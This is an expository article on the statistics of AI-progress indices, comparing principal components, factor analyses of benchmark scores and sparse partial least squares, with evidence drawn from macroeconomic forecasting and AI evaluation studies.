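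These figures are for very large tables. In a 20-by-20 table the component would do somewhat better on average, because even random weights have an average squared cosine of 1/20 with the true ones. It still couldn't beat the mean, because all the indicators in the example have the same loading, which makes equal weights the best possible. If the loadings differed, equal weights would no longer be best, but 20 dates would be too few to find out which indicators should get more weight. The formula also assumes that the rows are independent, which successive quarterly figures are not.

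An analyst with a few years of data on weakly related indicators should therefore start with equal weights. Principal components are worth using when the correlations are strong or the series are long, and when the loadings differ enough for the weights to matter.

### Diffusion indices in economics

Economists used principal components this way long before AI researchers did. From 1998 onwards, James Stock and Mark Watson developed a method for forecasting series such as industrial production from large collections of economic data. Barbarino and Bura (2017), in *A Unified Framework for Dimension Reduction in Forecasting*, describe the method in two steps. The forecaster first reduces all the series to a few components, which Stock and Watson called diffusion indices, then uses them to predict the series of interest by ordinary regression.

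The method works best when many series share a strong cause. If every pair among $k$ series correlates at $r$, the leading eigenvalue is $1+(k-1)r$, which grows as the forecaster adds series, while the other eigenvalues stay at $1-r$. With enough series and dates, the leading component approximates the hidden cause to any desired accuracy.

Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explain how this can fail. If the added series depend less and less on the common cause, the leading eigenvalue may stop growing, and then no amount of data will make the component accurate. In their notation, the loadings shrink in proportion to $N^{-\kappa}$, where $N$ is the number of series, and the method breaks down once $\kappa$ reaches 0.5. They cite evidence that some data sets used to illustrate strong common factors may not have them, and they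 describe the method's forecasting record as one of "mixed success".

Redundancy is common in economic data too. Barbarino and Bura give the example of a data set that contains industrial production along with its sub-indices for manufacturing and mining. Their concern is that near-duplicates make ordinary regression unreliable, but they also pull the first component towards industry. Because the component summarises whatever the data set contains most of, it can miss what drives the target series, which may be only a minor factor in the data. Supervised methods such as sparse partial least squares address this by using the target series to choose the weights.

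### The first uses in AI

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components to forecast the abilities of language models. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Researchers normally fit one by training a series of increasingly large models, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected scores for 77 existing models from 21 families. All were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Less than 1% of the scores were missing.

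The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, as general capability. They read the second as reasoning, because it emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third as programming. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation. The same amount of compute produced different levels of capability in different families.

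Ruan and colleagues then used the three components to predict results on harder tasks. For a task on which a model has error rate $E$, they assumed that

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E}=\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\alpha$$

where $S_1$ to $S_3$ are the model's three component scores. With this equation, fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks that take several steps.

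These predictions are good evidence that a few numbers summarise most of what the benchmarks measured in those models, but little evidence about whether the second and third numbers really measure reasoning and programming. Any other three independent mixtures of the same components would give the same predictions. The method also forces the components to be uncorrelated, whereas real skills in reasoning and programming probably rise together. The 80% also depends on the sample. Each family contained models of different sizes, and larger models tend to be better at everything, which raises all the correlations. Ruan and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

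Later researchers have kept the idea but questioned the interpretation of the components as capabilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the observational laws predicted performance more accurately than laws based on compute or model size, and notes that they treat the components directly as capabilities. Zhu used a stricter test, predicting each benchmark from factors estimated without that benchmark. Principal components also require a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues had one, but Epoch AI does not have one.

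Two months after Ruan and colleagues, a group led by the Center for AI Safety used the first component to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the safety of AI models really measure general capability (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024, *Safetywashing*). They standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including WinoGrande, and computed the first component separately for 27 base models and 26 chat models. It accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Each model's score on the component was its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56, about 2.6 standard deviations below the average.

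The first component's share of the variance mostly reflects how strongly the benchmarks correlate. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between the capability benchmarks for chat models. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had that correlation, the first component's share would be $(1+11\times0.675)/12$, or 70%, almost the same as the figure they found. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would still be 1/12, or 8%.

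Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their results on each safety benchmark, treating anything below 0.40 as low. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations and which they classed as a test of alignment with human preferences. It was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. They concluded that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

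A high correlation across models doesn't prove that a test measures capability, because larger models may also have had more safety training. MT-Bench scores correlated as strongly with training compute (0.80) as with the capabilities score, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

The capabilities score has also become outdated along with its benchmarks, since leading models have probably come close to the maximum score on WinoGrande. Placing a new model on the 2024 scale would require running all 12 old tests, and recomputing the component with new models would change the weights used in every earlier score.

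## Whether benchmark scores share one dimension

An index like Epoch AI's assumes a single hidden ability, which psychologists call a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after finding that scores on different mental tests were correlated. AI benchmark scores are also correlated, usually more strongly. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test scores and often 75% or more in AI benchmark scores. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining variance contains further dimensions, and about what the first dimension is.

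### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that these factors were far from independent, with comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, a measure of model size. The three-factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, which the researchers expected with so few language models.

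In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They first tried to group the tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it could reflect what the language models had learned.

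### One factor in Zhu's data

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks judged in pairs), Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking (multi-step banking work) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require software tools). Across the 96 configurations with complete scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

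Parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data, had kept only one factor. Zhu still fitted three to see how dominant the first was, because a single factor would account for all of the shared variance by definition. The sums of their squared loadings were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the part that benchmarks share. This figure depends on the method, rising to 94.5% with rank correlations, 91.8% with logit scores, and 90.2% with one row for each base model. The first factor is dominant in all four cases, but none of the figures measures its dominance precisely.

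Part of the dominance could come from the shared rise in scores over time, so Zhu removed each benchmark's straight-line trend with release date. If two benchmarks correlate at $r$ with each other and at $d$ with date, their correlation after the adjustment is

$$r'=\frac{r-d^2}{1-d^2}$$

With $r=0.8$ and $d=0.6$, for example, the correlation falls to 0.69.

In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7). The interval includes zero, so it is unclear from the 96 configurations whether the drop is real. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, based partly on a misreading of an earlier study's results, and reported that the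 main result failed to meet it.

Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or higher on the same one. That factor covers more than paid work, because Terminal-Bench Hard, classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also loaded on it (0.82 and 0.69).

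### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Zhu also ran a predictive test, which left out one benchmark at a time:

1. Remove one economic benchmark from the table and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Fit a prediction of the removed benchmark on four groups, using either the plain mean of the other 11 benchmarks or three factor scores estimated from those four groups alone.
3. Predict the scores in the fifth group, and repeat until every group has been predicted once.
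4. Compare the errors of the two predictions.

The mean explained 77% of the variance in the held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The factors had a mean squared error on standardised scores 0.037 lower than the mean did (interval 0.019 to 0.055). These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small to limit overfitting.

Several factors could predict better than the mean even if only one ability existed, because regression can weight the benchmarks better than the mean, which weights them equally. But the gain would be small. If a single cause made every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the mean of 11 would explain 77% of the variance in the twelfth, which is the observed figure, and perfect knowledge of the cause would explain 79%. The factors explain 81%, slightly above that limit, which suggests a small amount of structure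 beyond the single cause. The calculation is rough, since the economic benchmarks may depend on the common cause more than the average benchmark does.

The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was larger, at 0.048, so the extra structure wasn't specific to economic work. When Zhu removed one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the gain could come from their similarity to the one removed. Removing all four at once would be a stricter test.

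One factor on its own explained only 11% of the held-out variance, while the plain mean explained 77%. Zhu computed the factor scores in a way that largely removes what correlated factors share, so that single predictor probably contained little of the general ability. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that general ability predicts badly.

The advantage of several factors reversed with two methods based on decision trees: using the factors instead of the mean raised the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting. Tree methods group the training rows by a series of cut-offs and predict from the rows in each group. With fewer than 80 training rows, each prediction is based on few rows, and splitting on three inputs makes this worse. Both methods were also less accurate than ridge regression when they used only the mean. The reversal is therefore more likely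 to reflect the small sample than the benchmarks. Still, Zhu didn't specify in the plan which method to use to decide the question, so the result is weaker than if ridge regression had been chosen in advance.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A second dimension can improve predictions even when it is too small for parallel analysis to retain. Suppose 12 benchmarks fall into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.84 within each group and 0.74 between groups. The first two eigenvalues are then 9.64 and 0.76. For a table the size of Zhu's, the second eigenvalue would have to exceed 1.57, so parallel analysis retains only one factor. But while the mean of the other 11 benchmarks explains 77% of the variance in the twelfth, separate means of those 11 by group explain 81%. This example almost exactly reproduces Zhu's two results.

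Parallel analysis also makes it hard to detect any factor after a dominant one. Its threshold comes from random tables in which all 12 units of variance are noise. The first factor accounts for 9.5 units here, which leaves only 2.5 for the other 11 eigenvalues. If one cause made every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.79, sampling error in a table of 96 rows would raise the second eigenvalue only to about 0.4, but Zhu observed 0.91. Benchmarks that follow the common factor less closely could explain part of the gap, but the parallel analysis result is poor evidence that no second dimension exists. A different rule, which rewards better fit and penalises extra factors, selected four factors on the same data.

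### How the models and the rule affect the answer

Correlations between benchmarks depend on how widely the models differ in ability. Suppose ability has variance $V$ across models, and each benchmark adds its own independent variation with variance 1. Two benchmarks then correlate at $V/(V+1)$. With $V=4$, the correlation is 0.8 and the first principal component of five benchmarks explains 84% of the variance. Halving the standard deviation of ability reduces $V$ to 1, which lowers the correlation to 0.5 and the first component's share to 60%. A sample that runs from tiny models to leading ones will therefore show a stronger general factor than a sample of leading models alone, even if the benchmarks measure the same ability in both.

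Trends in the general factor are hard to interpret. Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after the release-date trend was removed. It explained 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, and argues that release dates can't explain it because models within each period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so the earlier models had more time to diverge in ability.

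Krakauer reports that the first component's share of variance falls further, to 64%, among models released from late 2024 onwards. That figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a share of roughly 60%, so 64% is almost no evidence for or against specialisation.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models trade some skills against others. Removing the component would produce most of this negative correlation even without such trade-offs. When five benchmarks all correlate equally, it always leaves correlations of −0.25, because a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science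 remained correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53, which suggests two clusters of skills, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

The number of factors found depends as much on the retention rule as on the sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used parallel analysis on data from Artificial Analysis for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and also kept a single factor. That factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

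*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that the analysis used Kaiser's rule, which keeps eigenvalues above 1, together with a threshold for cumulative variance. Kaiser's rule can find eight factors when only one exists. If a single ability made all 44 benchmarks correlate at 0.5, sampling error with 60 models would lift about seven more eigenvalues above 1, whereas at 0.7 it would lift almost none. Judging whether the eight factors are real skills therefore requires knowing how strongly the benchmarks correlate and whether the factors reappear in a new set of models.

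Individual answers contain more information than benchmark totals. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures on repeated samples of questions. They preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor that affects every question and a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, neither used to fit it, the bifactor model assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single-factor model. A model with six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but reproduced the correlations between questions less well.

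The benchmark-specific factors may be less meaningful than they look. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks and found that the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. Some of the structure beyond the general factor therefore does not correspond to particular benchmarks, and may come from question format or duplicated content.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | How the researchers chose the structure | Result |
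|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of proposed structures | General factor and one narrower factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | Eight factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Fit and prediction of individual answers | General factor and six specific factors |

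Only the three studies that used parallel analysis found a single factor. The studies are also less independent than they appear in the table, because two used Artificial Analysis data and two used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are modified versions of the same few base models.

### What the further dimensions contain

The most widely discussed candidate for a second dimension comes from Epoch AI, which nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models rank high on it. Models that score high on it do better on agentic tasks, and worse on mathematics and vision, than their general capability would suggest. This pattern could reflect one company's priorities as easily as a distinct ability.

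A 2026 four-axis extension of the ECI includes people as test-takers, which makes a single scale much harder to defend. Most people find the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks easy but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both kinds of test. The four axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. They predicted left-out scores much better than one axis did.

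The identity of these axes is less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. It is also doubtful that the fourth axis represents a skill, because no one had run its most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024.

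A battery can also look one-dimensional because it leaves out an ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of figures. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual puzzles, although only six models had scores on both. Yet the researchers also tested working memory and switching between rules, and the combined score on all their tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average. With so few models, these results are a reason to add visual reasoning to a battery, but they don't yet prove that it is a separate factor.

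### Ability, scale or shared training

The first factor could be a general ability that models use across many tasks. It could also stand in for scale or release date, if larger and newer models score higher on everything for unrelated reasons. Or it could result from shared training practice, if developers who are good at training for one skill are good at training for the others, or optimise for the same benchmarks. These explanations can overlap, because greater scale may produce the ability.

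Model size accounts for part of the general factor. Zhu reports that Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with parameter count. When Kearns removed the trend with size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that the general factor rose reliably with size, whereas the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, which also rose.

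Parameter count and a linear date trend don't fully explain the correlations between benchmark scores, since some correlation remains after adjusting for both. Scale in a broader sense could still explain what remains, because models of the same size can differ greatly in training data and compute. In the 58 configurations with known training compute, however, Zhu found that adjusting for both compute and date reduced the first factor's share no further than adjusting for date alone.

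Adjusting for size, like adjusting for date, can remove real differences in ability. A buyer can use the adjusted scores to check whether models of the same age or size still differ along one dimension, but not whether progress over time was general. Kearns therefore proposed a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores. This model had no dominant factor, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the principal-component method that Ruan and colleagues used.

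Evidence about training practice is mostly indirect. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the specific factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, but lower on the one for MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. This practice evidently changed the models' profile of skills without raising them all. But the leaderboard's contributors chose how to tune their models, so models with different tuning may also have differed in other ways.

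Experiments could separate the explanations better than another factor analysis of public scores. Researchers could train copies of one model on different skills, then test every copy on all the skills. If training on one skill improved many others, that would support a general ability, while improvement only in the trained skill would suggest that the general factor comes from developers working on everything at once. Researchers could also train one set of models that differ only in size, and another set of the same size that differ in training methods. Scale would be the better explanation if the general factor were strong in the first set and weak in the second.

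New private tests of skills that developers haven't targeted would be another check. If benchmark scores correlate because of a general ability, a model's existing index score should predict its rank on those tests, even among models of the same size and date. If they correlate because of shared training, the prediction should get worse the less the tests resemble what developers train for.

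## Sparse partial least squares: weights from what is to be forecast

Partial least squares, which the statistician Herman Wold introduced in 1966, sets the indicators' weights using the quantity an analyst wants to forecast, such as AI companies' revenue. This quantity is called the target. Principal components summarise the indicators without using the target.

### Covariance with a target

Let $c_j$ be the covariance between standardised indicator $j$ and the target $y$. An index with weights $w_j$ then has covariance $\sum_j w_jc_j$ with the target. Partial least squares makes this covariance as large as possible, with the squared weights again adding up to 1. The solution is to weight each indicator in proportion to its own covariance with the target:

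$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

If the target is standardised too, $c_j$ is simply a correlation.

The covariance between an index and its target equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The method therefore favours an index that both varies a lot and follows the target. It is a compromise between principal components, which maximise only variance, and ordinary regression, which maximises only correlation.

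The three benchmarks from the section on principal components show the difference. The two coding tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with the knowledge test. Suppose the target correlates at 0.3 with each coding test and at 0.6 with the knowledge test.

| Index | Weight of each coding test | Weight of knowledge test | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
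| Partial least squares, one component | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge test alone | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Partial least squares does much better than the principal component but slightly worse than the knowledge test alone. The two coding tests provide largely the same information, but the method gives weight to both because it calculates each indicator's weight separately.

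### The algorithm

Further components can correct this. Groen and Kapetanios describe the procedure, which in full runs as follows:

1. Standardise the indicators and subtract the mean from the target.
2. Compute each indicator's covariance with the target and use these covariances as weights.
3. Add up the weighted indicators to form a component.
4. Regress the target and every indicator on the component, and keep only what it leaves unexplained.
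5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on these residuals until there are enough components.
6. Regress the original target on all the components.

The last regression combines the components into one weighted sum of the indicators, so the result is still a single index. In the example, two components are enough to reach the best possible correlation, 0.61. With as many components as indicators, the method gives the same answer as ordinary regression, if that answer is unique. It then offers no protection against overfitting, or fitting accidents of the sample that won't recur.

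### Setting small weights to zero

Ordinary partial least squares gives some weight to every indicator whose covariance with the target isn't exactly zero. In a short series, many of these covariances are due to chance. With 20 dates, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard error of about 0.23, so an observed correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is weak evidence of a link.

Chun and Keleş (2010) developed a version that removes weak indicators, in *Sparse Partial Least Squares Regression for Simultaneous Dimension Reduction and Variable Selection*. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. With a single target, this amounts to soft thresholding, which moves every covariance towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero:

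$$\tilde c_j=\operatorname{sign}(c_j)\,\max\left(|c_j|-\eta\max_i|c_i|,\;0\right)$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the threshold as a fraction of the largest covariance. When $\eta$ is 0, the method is ordinary partial least squares, and as $\eta$ approaches 1, only the indicator with the largest covariance remains.

Suppose four indicators have covariances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with the target, and $\eta$ is one half. The threshold is 0.3, and the covariances become 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2}=0.36$ gives weights of 0.83, 0.55, 0 and 0. Without the threshold, the weights would be 0.74, 0.62, 0.25 and 0.12.

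Soft thresholding also changes the relative weights of the remaining indicators. The first had 1.2 times the weight of the second before thresholding, and now has 1.5 times. An analyst who doesn't want this can use the threshold only to select indicators, then weight them in proportion to their original covariances, which gives weights of 0.77 and 0.64.

In the example with three benchmarks, a threshold of one half removes both coding tests and keeps only the knowledge test, which raises the index's correlation with the target from 0.57 to 0.60. Sparsity helps here because the coding tests mostly added variation unrelated to the target. It would hurt if many indicators each contained a little separate information about the target.

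### Validation in order of time

The analyst still has to choose the threshold and the number of components. Analysts usually do this by cross-validation. They set aside random parts of the data, fit each version of the model to the rest, and keep the version that best predicts the parts set aside. Random parts are unsuitable for most time series because a model fitted to February and April, for example, can predict March partly by interpolation, which a real forecaster cannot do.

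Groen and Kapetanios chose the number of components separately for every month in which they made a forecast. For each month of roughly the previous three years, they fitted models with one to six components to the data up to that month and compared the forecasts with what had happened. They then used the number with the smallest mean squared error for the new forecast. A threshold can be chosen in the same way. Four thresholds and two numbers of components would make eight versions to compare.

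An analyst forecasting a year ahead has to leave the last twelve months of trial forecasts out of this comparison, because she doesn't yet know how they turned out. Data cleaning should also use only data available at the time of the forecast. Assunção and Fernandes (2024), in *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares*, trained each model only on earlier quarters, but they first trimmed extreme values using a window centred on each quarter, which included later quarters. They report similar results for Portugal without the trimming, so using later data probably mattered little there.

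The forecasts used to choose a version can't also show how accurate it is. The best of eight versions will usually have been partly lucky, and only later data can show how much.

### Evidence from economic forecasting

Economists have tested these methods on much longer series than AI researchers have. *Sparse Partial Least Squares in Time Series for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Fuentes, Poncela and Rodríguez, 2012) forecasts inflation using Stock and Watson's 132 monthly US series, which run from January 1960 to December 2003. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts from March 1970 to December 2003, relative to an autoregression that predicts inflation only from its past four values. A ratio of 0.6 means the mean squared error was 40% smaller.

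| Months ahead | Principal components | Targeted predictors | Partial least squares | Sparse partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.937 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| 6 | 0.670 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.586 |
| 12 | 0.609 | 0.570 | 0.716 | 0.573 |
| 24 | 0.523 | 0.464 | 0.708 | 0.493 |

Jushan Bai and Serena Ng's targeted predictors method first selects indicators related to the target, then computes principal components from those alone. It does about as well as sparse partial least squares. Ordinary partial least squares, which uses the target but keeps every indicator, does worse than principal components at three of the four horizons. In these data, the gain seems to come mostly from discarding irrelevant indicators, and much less from weighting the rest by their covariance with the target.

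The table overstates the accuracy of both forms of partial least squares, because Fuentes and colleagues show results only for the number of components that turned out to forecast best. That could explain small gaps such as 0.935 against 0.937. The advantage over principal components was also less consistent in an updated set of 112 series. For March 1970 to December 2010, the sparse method had ratios of 0.960, 0.621, 0.604 and 0.535 at the four horizons, and principal components had 0.905, 0.791, 0.605 and 0.481. The sparse method was clearly better only at six months.

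How the model used past values of the target made a large difference. When Fuentes and colleagues treated past inflation as another indicator, ordinary partial least squares had a ratio of 1.374 one month ahead, compared with 1.000 when they put past inflation directly into the final regression. The method had spread its weight over so many series that recent inflation, the most useful of them, received little. The sparse version discarded most of the others and had a ratio of 0.920.

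Groen and Kapetanios compared ordinary partial least squares with principal components on 105 monthly US series. They forecast inflation, unemployment, industrial production and the federal funds rate (the US central bank's main interest rate) one, three and twelve months ahead. For 1972 to 2006, partial least squares had the smaller error in nine of the twelve comparisons. Its root mean squared error was up to 20% lower, with the largest gain for industrial production a year ahead. From 1985 onwards, it had the smaller error in ten of the twelve, but never by more than 5%. In those calmer years, an autoregression predicted industrial production a year ahead better than either method.

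They also proved a result for indicators that are only weakly related to one another, the case in which principal components can fail however much data there is. Suppose the target is $y=\sum_j\alpha_jx_j$ plus noise. The covariance of indicator $i$ with the target is then $\sum_j r_{ij}\alpha_j$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between indicators $i$ and $j$. If the indicators are almost uncorrelated, this is close to $\alpha_i$, so the covariances are nearly the right weights, and partial least squares does not need a common factor to find them. But the proof requires the number of indicators to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of dates. For 20 quarters of data that square root is about 4.5, so an analyst with so short a series can take little reassurance from the theorem.

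Assunção and Fernandes used shorter series, which makes their study more relevant to AI. They forecast quarterly growth in gross domestic product, training on 59 quarters and testing on the 36 quarters from 2015 to 2023. For Portugal, with 14 indicators, forecasts from one component had a mean absolute error of 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for ordinary regression and 0.58 for both ridge regression and lasso, which, like the sparse method, sets some coefficients to zero.

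The differences were larger elsewhere. In Spain, one component had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.58 for ridge regression, the best method other than partial least squares. One component was best in all the European cases, but in the United States two or three components did better (0.47, against 0.52 for one). Most of the gains came after 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the usual relationships. In France and the euro area, partial least squares was the worst of the regression methods from 2015 to 2019. The study didn't include principal components, and it used four to 14 indicators, which economists had already chosen for their relevance. The results support using a simple weighted sum when conditions change, but provide little evidence about finding a few useful indicators among a hundred.

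In *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares*, Ahn and Bae (2022) model indicators that are related to the target only through common factors. With enough data, partial least squares and principal components then both give the best possible forecast. Partial least squares, commonly believed to predict better, may simply need fewer components. If several factors explain equal amounts of the indicators' variance, one partial least squares component can replace all of them. In their simulations, a second or third component generally helped little and often made forecasts worse, and cross-validation did not always find the best number.

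### How much a short series can mislead

A component fitted to a target will correlate with it even if none of the indicators is related to it. Each indicator has some chance covariance with the target, and the method gives the indicator a weight of the same sign, so the chance covariances add up. Ahn and Bae show that this effect disappears only when dates far outnumber indicators.

Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. With $k$ independent, normally distributed indicators and $n$ independent dates, the first component will explain on average a share

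$$\frac{k}{k+n-2}$$

of the variance of a target that is unrelated to all of them. For a single indicator this is $1/(n-1)$, the usual figure for one irrelevant predictor. For 20 indicators and 20 dates it is 53%, and even with 200 dates it is 9%.

One component can therefore fit as much noise as several ordinary coefficients. With five unrelated indicators and 20 dates, it explains 22% of the variation by chance, about as much as four irrelevant predictors would in an ordinary regression. If the five indicators were copies of one another, the figure would be 5%. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010) likewise finds that the method typically uses more degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of freely fitted coefficients) than it has components, and that it uses more when the indicators are less correlated.

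Thresholding doesn't remove the problem, because it keeps the indicators with the strongest chance correlations. Among 20 series unrelated to the target, the strongest correlation with the target over 20 dates will be about 0.47. A threshold of half that value would keep about six of the 20.

Groen and Kapetanios simulated how the method performs in short series. The table gives its squared forecast errors relative to those of principal components, for 20 almost unrelated indicators. One version of the method uses a single component, and the other chooses the number of components by time-ordered validation.

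| Dates | Indicators can explain half of the target: one component | Half: number chosen by validation | A fifth: one component | A fifth: number chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Partial least squares is clearly better than the principal component with 200 dates, but with 20 it is better only if the target is fairly predictable. With 20 dates, validation makes it worse whether or not the target is predictable, because there are too few trial forecasts to make a reliable choice. The principal component is a weak method here, since unrelated indicators have no common movement for it to summarise, so a ratio of 1.35 is a very poor result.

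### Targets for an AI index

No published index of AI progress appears to use partial least squares, sparse or not, so using it for this purpose is a proposal. The first decision would be which target to forecast, and there are at least four candidates.

| Target | One row for each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Model | Depends on a particular set of tasks |
| Score on a later benchmark | Model | Developers may optimise for it too |
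| Revenue of AI companies | Date | Also reflects prices, marketing and supply |
| Share of firms using AI | Date | Changes slowly and depends on the survey question |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of this. They reflect useful work more closely than most benchmark scores do, but become unreliable once models can complete nearly all of the longest tasks in the set. The indicators should exclude benchmarks that contain the same tasks, or the index will include some of the results it is meant to predict.

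If the forecast target were a later benchmark, the index would show which current tests best predict how models will do on future ones. Zhu's held-out test, which predicted one benchmark from the others, was close to this, but it split the models at random rather than by date. Developers of a new benchmark mostly test recent, strong models, and this narrow range of ability would make the weights harder to estimate.

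Revenue and adoption measure how AI affects the economy, which many readers care about more than test scores. But they provide very few independent observations. Three years of quarterly data give 12 dates, over which ten unrelated indicators would explain about half of the target's variance by chance. Forecasting a year ahead is harder still, because 12 quarters contain only eight year-ahead growth figures, of which at most two cover periods that don't overlap.

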